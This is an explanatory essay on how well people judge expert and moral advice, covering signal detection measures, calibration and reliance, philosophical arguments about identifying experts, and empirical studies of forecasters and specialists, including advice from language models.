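# How Accurately People Judge the Quality of Moral and Expert Advice

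## What it means to judge advice well, and how it is measured

Advice mostly passes from someone who knows more to someone who knows less. The advice taker (experimenters often say "judge") must still decide whom to believe and what to do. Psychologists study how well people manage this by giving them advice of known quality. Other researchers follow clients, patients and students. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can do it at all, and some hold that a non-expert cannot identify an expert. In recent years many people have also begun to consult large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. People can ask them about a rash, a contract or a quarrel with a sister, and the models usually give reasons with their answers.

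Suppose a woman's 84-year-old father has fallen twice at home. His doctor tells her he should move into a care home. A social worker who visits him every week tells her he can stay where he is if someone comes in each morning. He wants to stay. She has no training in medicine or social care, and she cannot follow both pieces of advice.

She has to answer four questions that people easily confuse. Is the doctor a good adviser, someone whose advice is usually right or useful? Is this particular advice good? It may be better or worse than the doctor's usual advice. How sure should she be of her answer? How much should she let the advice influence her decision? She might think the doctor is probably right and still try a month of morning visits, because selling her father's flat is hard to undo.

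Researchers use the term discrimination for how well a person's ratings or choices separate good advice from bad. Calibration is how closely their confidence in advice matches the share of it that is right. Reliance is how far their decision moves toward the advice, whatever they think of its quality.

### One hundred pieces of advice

To score how well someone judges advice, researchers need a series of judgements rather than a single decision. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 2013) describes the subjectivist view of probability, in which a degree of belief is an internal state and there is no correct value in the world to check it against. If a woman is 85% sure of her doctor's advice and it turns out badly, she may still have been exactly as sure as she should have been.

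Suppose, then, that a person receives 100 pieces of advice, 60 of them good and 40 bad, and sorts them like this:

| | Good advice | Bad advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| Rejected | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

This person accepts 80% of the good advice and 60% of the bad. The gap between the two rates is what reveals some discrimination; someone who accepted 72% of each would have none. Psychologists condense the two rates into one number with signal detection theory, which they first used to study how well people pick out a faint tone from silence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

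d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of good advice a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of bad advice they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0.84 for 80% and 0.25 for 60%, so d-prime, the difference between them, is about 0.59. A d-prime of zero means the person cannot tell good advice from bad, and the scale has no upper limit. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation for people who take advice from AI systems.

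The theory predicts that a person with a d-prime of 0.59, shown one good and one bad piece of advice side by side, would pick the good one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure assumes that the impressions good and bad advice make on the person follow two bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal widths "particularly suspect", and a researcher who records only whether people accept or reject advice cannot test whether the widths are equal.

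D-prime is useful because acceptance rates mix the ability to tell good advice from bad with a general readiness to say yes. A warier person with the same d-prime would accept about 62% of the good advice and 38% of the bad. That person would follow much less bad advice but reject much more good advice, and would be no better at telling them apart. Signal detection theory measures the readiness to say yes separately, as response bias, which is negative for people who tend to accept. It is about −0.55 for the less wary person in the example.

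The share of good advice among what the person accepted is also a poor measure of discrimination, because it depends on how much of the advice they received was good. Here the share is 48 out of 72, or 67%. It would have been 60% if they had accepted everything, so their judgement raised it by seven points. If 90 of the 100 pieces had been good, the same two acceptance rates would have produced a share of 92%, with no change in the person's skill.

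### Being sure

Suppose the same person reports being, on average, 85% sure that the advice they accepted was good. Since 67% of it was good, they are overconfident by 18 points. They could correct this by reporting 67% confidence instead, without getting any better at spotting bad advice.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, or vice versa. Since 60 of the 100 pieces of advice are good, someone who gave every piece a 60% chance of being good would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination. Someone who gave each good piece a 99% chance and each bad piece a 90% chance would rank every good piece above every bad one, but their average confidence would be about 95%, far above the 60% that are good. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction between knowing the average error rate and knowing which items are errors.

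Researchers can measure both calibration and discrimination from one set of ratings. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) show people an LLM's answer with its explanation and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. To measure calibration, they sort the ratings into bands of equal width and find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more ratings. To measure discrimination, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer was rated higher. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The calibration measure ignores the direction of the gaps, so it doesn't show whether people trusted the system too much or too little.

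### Following the advice

Researchers need to measure what people think of advice separately from what they do with it. In the experiments of *Using Advice and Assessing Its Quality* (2000), participants used advice from four sources to reach their own judgement and also estimated the probability that the advice would be correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) likewise distinguishes trust, an attitude that people report, from reliance, which researchers can observe. The two can differ because people may have to use a system they distrust.

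When the advice is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice. The person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate. Say the woman puts the chance that her father will fall again this year at 40%. The doctor says 60%, and she settles on 46%. With the formula that Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, uses, her weight of advice is:

(final − first) ÷ (advice − first) = (46 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.3

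A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, 1 means she adopted the doctor's figure, and 0.5 means she averaged the two. The measure doesn't work when the final estimate falls outside the range between the first estimate and the advice, or when the advice matches the first estimate. Whether 0.3 is a good weight depends on how accurate each of them is and whether their errors are related. If the doctor's estimates are generally no more accurate than hers, and their errors are unrelated, she would do better on average with a weight of 0.5. If the doctor is much more accurate, she should give the advice more weight than that.

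For advice on which option to choose, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the recommendation, and treats the difficulty of telling good signals from bad as a separate source of loss. A calculation using a model from Berger and colleagues shows why the separation matters. Suppose a person answering yes-or-no questions alone is right 60% of the time and the adviser is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When the two agree, the person's answer doesn't change. When they disagree, the person follows right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time, as in the table above. The person ends up right on 78.4% of the questions, which is far better than 60% but below the 80% they would reach by always following the adviser. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, choosing when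 to follow the advice gives 64.8%, against 60% for always following it. So whether people should rely on their own ability to tell good advice from bad depends on how good that ability is and how good the adviser is. Someone whose ability is real but modest may do better by always following a good adviser.

Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept bad advice and under-reliance when they reject good advice. The table includes 24 cases of over-reliance and 12 of under-reliance. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional method that credits people with appropriate reliance when they start with the right answer, receive correct advice and keep their answer. A newer method counts only cases in which the person and the adviser initially disagreed, because a person who already agreed may have ignored the advice.

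### Who decides which advice was good

All of this assumes that someone can sort the 100 pieces into 60 good and 40 bad. A study's standard of correctness is whatever it uses to sort them, and four kinds are common.

The strictest way to measure the quality of advice is to compare it with a known answer. Yaniv asked students what year the Suez Canal opened, and Steyvers and colleagues used exam and trivia questions. With an answer key, a researcher can mark every piece of advice right or wrong. But this method only works for questions that have already been settled, and people most want advice about questions that haven't.

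A measured outcome comes closer to real decisions. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalyse, participants predicted whether an offender would be rearrested, and court records showed whether they were right. Outcomes can show how often an adviser's predictions come true. They are weaker evidence about a single recommendation, because sound advice can end badly through luck and nobody sees what would have happened under the advice not taken. If the father moves and never falls again, his daughter still does not know whether he would have fallen at home.

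When researchers have no correct answer or outcome to compare advice with, they may ask a panel of experts to rate it. The ratings can show whether the advice meets a profession's standards but not whether the profession is right, so they are of little use to someone who doubts the profession.

The last kind is a majority verdict, which counts advice as good if most of the people asked agree with it. This directly establishes what most people think, and it can also be evidence that the advice is accurate. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) explain in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* that when people judge better than chance and make independent errors, they agree more often the more accurate they are, because the truth is what they have in common. Someone who is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of them and with a 60% accurate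 adviser on 54%. Agreement stops tracking accuracy in this way if the two share a bias, or if the adviser shapes the advice to fit what the person already believes. Asking more people does not remove a shared bias. Yaniv treats an estimate as the truth plus a constant bias plus random error, so averaging many estimates shrinks the random error but not any bias they share.

### When the advice is moral

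The doctor and the social worker disagree partly about how likely another fall is, which records from enough similar patients could settle. They also disagree about how much safety is worth to a man who wants to stay in his own home, and whether his daughter may overrule him. Even if they agreed on every probability, falls data would not settle this disagreement, because someone first has to judge how bad a broken hip is compared with losing a home. Nearly everyone accepts the same answers to some moral questions, but people seldom need advice on those.

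Some parts of moral advice can be judged without an agreed answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI systems, separates which values a system reflects from whether it can work out what those values require in practice. An adviser who says that the father's wishes come first, and then recommends the care home without asking him, has made a mistake that people of any moral outlook can see. Researchers have looked for standards that detect at least this kind of mistake, and they use five substitutes for an agreed answer.

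The simplest standard is the consensus verdict. It applies the majority standard to moral questions, where that standard is weaker because people who grew up in the same society did not reach their moral views independently. Majorities can also be wrong about morality, as they were when they approved of slavery.

Expert ratings usually come from people trained in moral philosophy, who have thought longest about such questions. To rely on these ratings, the advice taker has to accept that ethicists know better than others what to do, which many people dispute. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects to any human "ground truth" of this sort, arguing that it does not carry over to settings where people hold different values.

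Researchers can test whether judgements are consistent without deciding which ones are correct. They can reword a question, or change a detail that shouldn't matter, and see whether the judgement changes. *EvalMORAAL* (2025), which covers 23 moral topics across 64 countries, draws five responses from a model to each question and measures how similar the judgements are. It also records how often other models accept a model's reasoning as coherent, which is a measure of consensus among models. An adviser who fails a consistency test is unreliable whatever moral view one holds, but an adviser who passes may still be consistently wrong.

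Other researchers grade the soundness of the stated reasons. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, score whether an LLM identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weights them, connects them to reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and notices when it lacks information. An adviser who never asks whether the father understands the danger would lose marks for missing that information, even if the verdict were defensible. However, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that marking schemes written by people fail to credit some reasonable analyses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a system can produce successful answers to moral cases without the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them, so good marks don't establish that it has either. This may matter less to the daughter than to a philosopher,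 provided the system keeps giving equally good answers.

Later outcomes are the remaining substitute. A researcher can return after a year and ask the daughter whether she regrets the decision, whether she and her father still speak, and how he is. Her answers are evidence of how things went, but people tend to make peace with their choices, she doesn't know how the other choice would have turned out, and her father may give a different account.

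## Arguments about whether a non-expert can identify an expert

The daughter would like to know whether the doctor or the social worker is the better judge of her father's case, and it seems that only another doctor or social worker could tell her. The puzzle is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, a dialogue that W. R. M. Lamb translated into English in 1927. One of the speakers, Critias, proposes that temperance is a "science of science", which would let people know what they and others know and do not know. Socrates says this would be a great benefit if it existed. People would leave each task to whoever understood it, and households and states would run without error. He then argues that such a science could not even tell a real doctor from a false one:

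1. A doctor's knowledge is knowledge of health and disease.
2. To test whether a man has it, you must look at what he says and does about health and disease, and find out whether his words are true and his actions right.
3. Nobody can find that out without knowing medicine.
4. So only a doctor can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one or mistakenly thinks he is.

If this is right, most people who can recognise an expert don't need one. The third step is the weakest. A patient with no medical knowledge can notice that his fever has gone, so outsiders can check some of what a doctor says. Rasmussen, in a doctoral thesis on Plato's inconsistencies, argues that the refutation only seems to succeed, and that Plato was challenging readers to find the flaw in the model of knowledge behind it. Socrates' argument still applies to advice that outsiders cannot check, and much of the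 modern debate is about how much advice is of this kind.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could be justified in trusting one of two experts who disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople rely on experts blindly, because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson can have reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. He imagines you sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. If you open your eyes and find that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, you should stop believing him, and you don't need to know anything about the traffic to see why. Goldman then discusses five kinds of evidence about experts that a novice might be able to get.

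One source of evidence is the arguments the experts give. Much of what they say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot check whether it is true. She also can't tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. But she can see whether each expert answers the other's points. If the doctor answers every point the social worker makes, and the social worker has no answer to the doctor's, Goldman takes this as some sign that the doctor knows more, even if the daughter cannot check any of the answers. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign because people can practise them. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's manner is least trustworthy in settings such as court, where people pay a lot for a convincing one. An expert could also answer every point with a falsehood that the novice can't detect.

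She might instead count how many other experts side with each of the two. Goldman thinks this is often a bad idea, and he gives a proof. Say that two experts, X and Y, both believe some claim. Learning that X believes it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

P(X believes it, if it is true) ÷ P(X believes it, if it is false)

Learning that Y believes it too multiplies the odds again, by:

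P(Y believes it, if X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, if X does and it is false)

If X is a guru and Y is his blind follower, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so Y's agreement does not change the odds. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. If the daughter thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then hears that an expert who is right 80% of the time believes it, she should be 80% sure of it. A second expert with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise that to 94%, but a hundred blind followers of the first expert would leave it at 80%.

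Few experts are blind followers, but Goldman points out that people in one field often learn from the same teachers and opinion leaders. A novice rarely knows how much they have been influenced in this way, so she can't tell how much weight to give a majority of 60 to 40. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a mistake, but he thinks Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' agreement with a guru can be evidence about him if they compared several gurus before choosing him. It is much weaker evidence if they chose him because he already had a large following.

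Novices can also ask what other experts think of the two experts, usually by looking at their qualifications. Goldman treats a qualification as a kind of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have learned the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A degree is therefore only as reliable as the field that awards it. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions cared a great deal about credentials although their real expertise was very much in doubt.

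An outsider can often find out about experts' interests and biases more easily. Goldman reports a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. The gap doesn't prove that the company papers were wrong, since companies may have chosen to fund work on the more promising drugs. But a favourable conclusion is weak evidence when it comes from researchers who almost never reach an unfavourable one. Looking for bias doesn't help a novice choose between two experts who both have something to gain. It also doesn't help when a whole field shares a bias, because the novice has nobody outside the field to compare it with.

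Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, and they are also his answer to Plato. A statement that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. If an astronomer makes many such predictions correctly, a novice can conclude that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy. A novice can judge a mechanic in the same way, by whether the repairs work. Luck is a poor explanation for a good record when each question has thousands of possible answers, but a more plausible one when the questions are yes-or-no. Among 1,000 people who answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one will get all ten right.

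Once a novice knows that a few experts have good track records, the novice can reasonably extend some trust to the many others whom those experts have trained or recommended. But the records are hard to get. A juror can't leave the court to look up how often each expert witness has been right, and the daughter can't find out what happened to the doctor's last 50 patients who fell at home. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

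### What agreement reveals

Goldman's novice has no opinion on the question that she would trust. Real advice takers often have one, and they can always see whether an adviser agrees with it. Scientists also judge one another this way, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. It is possible to calculate how much this method can reveal about an adviser.

Take questions with two possible answers. The advice taker is right with probability p, the adviser is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability pq. They also agree when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q), because there is only one wrong answer to give. Adding the two and rearranging gives:

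probability of agreement = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

The adviser's accuracy is multiplied by 2p − 1, which is twice the margin by which the advice taker beats chance. If that margin is small, even advisers who differ greatly in accuracy will agree with her almost equally often. The table compares an adviser who is right 90% of the time with one who is right 60% of the time. The last column gives the number of questions she would need to ask each adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming a two-sided test at the 5% level and separate questions for each adviser.

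| Advice taker's own accuracy | Agrees with the 90% adviser | Agrees with the 60% adviser | Questions needed per adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 48% | about 1,075, to reach the wrong conclusion |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 60% | 58% | 52% | about 1,075 |
| 70% | 66% | 54% | about 258 |
| 80% | 74% | 56% | about 106 |

Someone who is right 60% of the time and asks each adviser one question a week would need more than 20 years to tell which adviser is better. If she learned the right answer each time, she could compare the advisers' accuracy rates of 90% and 60% directly and would need about 29 questions per adviser, however bad her own judgement was. Without feedback, someone who does worse than chance grows surer with experience that the worse adviser is the better one, and she has no way to discover that her judgement is worse than chance.

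Yes-or-no questions are the hardest case. If there are five possible answers and the wrong ones are equally tempting, two people who are both wrong will usually give different answers. An advice taker who is right 60% of the time would then agree with the two advisers 55% and 40% of the time, and about 170 questions per adviser would be enough to tell them apart. But many of the decisions people want advice on are between two options, such as whether to move a father into a care home.

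The calculation also assumes that the adviser does not know or care what the advice taker thinks. An adviser who repeats her opinion will agree with her 100% of the time, but will be right only as often as she is, say 60% of the time. If she judges advisers by agreement, she will prefer this one to an honest adviser who is right 90% of the time, because the honest adviser agrees with her on only 58% of questions. Even occasional repetition can mislead her. If an adviser who is right 60% of the time echoes her on one question in eight and answers the rest independently, agreement rises from 52% to 58%, and she can no longer use it to tell this adviser from the one who is right 90% of the time. In Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, participants who received no feedback tended to choose advisers who agreed with them.

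### Epistemic vigilance

The arithmetic applies to someone who can only count agreements, but people can do more than that. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They argue that because speakers often gain from misleading listeners, communication would not be as common as it is unless listeners could adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to collide with them but still pay some attention to where everyone is going.

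Sperber and colleagues have to account for well-known experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, which seemed to show that people believe whatever they hear and only afterwards, if at all, reject it. His participants read statements about the meaning of words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to make the effort to reject the statement. Other psychologists repeated the experiment with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and people no longer accepted them automatically.

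Studies of children suggest that vigilance starts early. At 16 months, children notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and by the age of two they often try to correct statements they believe to be false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before. By four, children can predict that a dishonest person will give them false information. These findings are good evidence that people use track records without anyone teaching them to. They are weaker evidence against Plato's argument, because a child who notices a misused word already knows the word.

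People can also examine the advice itself. Sperber and colleagues argue that understanding what someone says brings related beliefs to mind, so the listener can notice contradictions with little extra effort. If you think Gil is a doctor and a friend tells you he is 22, you will notice that one of these is probably wrong. A speaker who expects the listener to resist a claim for this reason has to offer an argument, which the listener then has to judge.

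Judging an argument can be much easier than producing one. The daughter could not assess her father's chances at home by herself. But if the doctor says he cannot stay there because he has to climb the stairs to the toilet, she can point out that there is one on the ground floor. Sperber and colleagues think people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate others' attempts to persuade them. This would explain why people are so one-sided when they look for arguments, since a speaker only needs reasons for her own side. Mercier suggests in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology* that such biases make it hazardous to reason alone but can be a smart way to divide the work when people argue with each other, since each side collects its own evidence and criticises the other's.

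This helps most when the listener can check the premises. The doctor might also say that one of her father's tablets makes him unsteady, and she would have to take the doctor's word for it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls settling the issue for oneself an extremely unpromising way to choose between experts, because their training gives them an advantage. A novice finds it especially hard to notice what an argument leaves out. The daughter can partly get round this by telling the social worker what the doctor said and asking what is missing, which is the division of work Mercier has in mind.

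Sperber and colleagues do not claim that vigilance works well everywhere, and they call several of their own assumptions "rather speculative". They report that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training. People also judge a stranger's trustworthiness after seeing their face for a tenth of a second, and they reach much the same judgement with unlimited time. This agreement shows that first impressions last, but not that either judgement is accurate.

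Vigilance works least well on reputations that spread beyond the people who know the person. Most people who pass on such a reputation have no evidence for it except that others believe it. Once a guru's reputation is high enough, followers who can't understand him may conclude that his words are too deep for them, though they would have dismissed the same words from a neighbour. *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* discusses a movement that does not welcome dissenters, and suggests that its members have moved from ordinary vigilance to recklessness. Institutions such as professional licensing, cross-examination and peer review can do some of the checking that individuals can't, though Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that these institutions can be inadequate or corrupt. The daughter can infer from the doctor's licence that he is probably not a complete fraud, but not whether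 he is right about her father.

### Moral experts

People can eventually see whether a predicted eclipse happened or a repair worked. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that there can also be experts on moral questions. He argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather the facts and think about them, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. For example, a daughter with a job may have to decide about a parent's care by the end of the month, while a philosopher who works on the care of old people may have thought about such cases for 20 years.

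*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority of whom agree with Singer that moral expertise exists and believe that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it. Goldman's advice about interests is a reason to discount this somewhat, since the respondents were in effect rating their own profession. Singer's argument lists conditions that ought to improve moral judgement but doesn't show that they do. Practice in argument might just make people better at defending what they already wanted to believe, so researchers have tested professional ethicists.

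The philosopher Sarah McGrath doubts that a novice could find out who the moral experts are. A novice can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but has no such independent check on a moral adviser. *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents doubts about moral expertise as a problem for moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks of them. If there are such facts, some people are presumably better than others at discovering them, and taking their word about euthanasia should be no stranger than taking a chemist's word about solvents, yet most people do find it strange.

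Without an independent check, the advice taker has to judge the adviser by counting how often his or her moral views agree with her own. Her position is worse than it appears from the table, because she will never learn whether her own moral judgement is better than chance, and a shared upbringing may have given her and her adviser the same errors.

Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, challenges McGrath's reasoning, which he takes to imply that he has no grounds for regarding his own moral judgement as more credible than other people's. One reason to resist this conclusion is that people can sometimes identify a particular advantage they have over someone who disagrees with them. The daughter knows that she has seen her father on good days and bad ones, and that the cousin who thinks she is being selfish has not visited for three years. She can know this without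 being able to rate her own or the cousin's moral judgement in general.

Michael Cholbi gives the puzzle in the *Charmides* a moral form, which he calls the credentials problem. Non-experts are the ones who need to find moral experts, but they don't know enough to tell whether someone's advice on a complicated moral question is correct, so they can't tell whether that person is an expert. Cholbi also thinks that reliably giving correct and well-justified advice isn't enough to make someone a moral expert, since a person could do that without feeling at all moved to follow it. A novice can often see whether advisers live by their own advice, but this doesn't show that the advice is correct, because plenty of people live by wrong principles.

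In a later paper, *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), he argues that part of being a moral expert is knowing the correct or best moral theory, and that experts need this knowledge to advise others. This would make experts even harder to identify, because philosophers have disagreed for centuries about which theory that is, and the daughter will not settle the question. But if a philosopher who cares only about consequences and another who puts duties first both say that her father may stay at home, they agree for different reasons. By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement should count for more than agreement between two members of the same school.

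One reply to the credentials problem is that non-experts know the answers to many easy moral questions and could use them to test an adviser. But almost every adviser would pass this test. Nobody in the daughter's case thinks she should leave her father on the floor, so asking about that would not help her choose between the doctor and the social worker.

A better reply is that non-experts can spot some moral mistakes without knowing the right answer. Besides contradicting himself, an adviser can get a fact wrong, for example by assuming that people do not fall in care homes, or ignore someone's interests. If he recommends morning visits without mentioning who will make them, the daughter will notice that he has not considered her.

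Such checks would be useful even if they missed much of the bad advice. Suppose, for illustration, that an advice taker can spot a mistake in half of all bad moral advice and a tenth of good moral advice. If she receives 60 good and 40 bad pieces of advice and rejects those with a visible mistake, she will keep 54 good ones and 20 bad ones. The share of good advice rises from 60% to 73%, although she has not identified any experts. The checks would help less with advisers who had learned which mistakes people look for and avoided only those. They also can't help her choose between two careful advisers who agree on the facts but give different weight to safety and independence.

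Alison Hills raises an objection to moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, that would apply even if people could reliably identify moral experts. She argues that people should aim to understand why an act is right or wrong, so that they can explain it and work out what to do in similar cases. Deference can give them a true belief without this understanding. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) review this and related objections in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, noting that it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Other philosophers have argued that people who defer fail to grow morally, contribute less to the moral life of their community, or lack virtue.

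These drawbacks are real, but they mainly affect the person who defers, whereas a wrong decision often harms someone else. David Enoch has defended moral deference on this ground. If relying on a better judge would make the daughter less likely to wrong her father, refusing to do so for the sake of her own moral development would be rather self-centred. The objection is stronger for someone who faces years of similar decisions and will need the understanding later.

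Moral deference may also seem odd for a reason that has little to do with morality. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that it looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to know than you are. Giving up your view on who will win an election because a neighbour who reads the same newspaper disagrees would be just as odd. If this explanation is correct, moral deference should stop seeming odd once the adviser clearly knows better, but the advice taker then has to establish that the adviser does.

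Landes and colleagues recommend weighing an adviser's reasons instead of deferring. In their example, a friend advises you against an expensive mountain bike and reminds you that you only want it for a flat, paved ride to work. You can see that he is right even if you have no opinion of his expertise in bicycles. People can also give some weight to the adviser's word and some to the reasons. Landes and colleagues think deference is especially inappropriate when the adviser is an LLM, because they believe that it produces advice from statistical patterns in language without any concern for truth. This objection is not decisive, because a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rightly rely on it because it has a good record. Nobody has such a record in moral matters, so the case for weighing reasons is stronger there, whether the adviser is a person or a machine.

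The daughter can weigh reasons without deciding who the expert is, though the result still depends on how well she can judge what she hears. She can check some of it herself. If the social worker tells her that her father would rather risk another fall than leave his flat, she can ask him.

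## Tests of the experts themselves

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise, but novices can rarely get hold of them. Researchers can build them by asking experts many questions, waiting until the correct answers are known, and scoring the experts' responses. They can then check whether the experts with the best reputations also have the best scores.

### Political forecasters

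The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of this kind for almost 20 years and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between countries. Collins explains in his notes on the book that for each question the expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

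Tetlock scored the experts on discrimination as well as calibration, because someone who always gave each of the three possible outcomes a one-in-three chance would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about politics.

The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that a rule predicting that the recent past would continue outperformed them, and that more sophisticated models did far better. Knowing more about a subject raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Only their style of thinking separated better experts from worse ones. Tetlock called the two groups "foxes" and "hedgehogs", names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, while foxes combine many small and sometimes conflicting pieces of information,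 remember their past mistakes and can see the case for the opposite outcome. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. A novice could look for foxes' habits in an adviser, though an adviser who has them will probably sound less sure.

IARPA, a research agency that works for the American intelligence services, then paid for a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes the design. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events, mostly between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so nobody could do well just by calling unlikely things unlikely. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors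 for each possible outcome. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance, and its failure to happen a 30% chance, gets this score if it happens:

(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18

A perfect score is 0. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5, and someone who is certain and wrong scores 2. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports r, the expected score is 2[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²], which is lowest when r equals p.

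The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It trained volunteers in probability and had many of them work in teams. After the first year, it put the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times report *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Some of the top 2% in any year will have been lucky, but the superforecasters as a group didn't fall back to the average on new questions, as lucky guessers would.

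Tetlock's first study gave people good reason to doubt political experts in general. The tournament showed that some forecasters are much better than others, and that anyone can identify them by scoring their forecasts, provided the questions resolve within about a year. Scoring works equally well for AI systems. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time.

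### Standing among colleagues

The daughter can't hold a tournament for doctors. She could ask other doctors what they think of hers, which was one of Goldman's suggestions. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether this kind of reputation tracks accuracy. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, animal health and ecology. The procedure went like this:

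1. Participants briefly described their training, experience and current role to each other.
2. Each of them privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on questions about the workshop's subject. A person's standing was the average rating from the others.
3. They privately answered between five and ten questions about quantities that the researchers could check, from sources such as unpublished experimental results and official databases.
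4. They saw everyone's answers, discussed the differences with a facilitator and privately answered again.

The specialists agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between people's self-ratings and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. It was high even in workshops where most people were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. Participants seem to have relied mainly on the introductions, since more experienced people were rated higher in every workshop. A novice who asks doctors about a colleague they barely know may therefore learn nothing that isn't on the colleague's CV.

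Standing predicted accuracy much less well. If positive numbers mean that better-regarded people were more accurate, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it. None was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that every group had at least one consistently accurate member, and that the only way to find these people is to test them.

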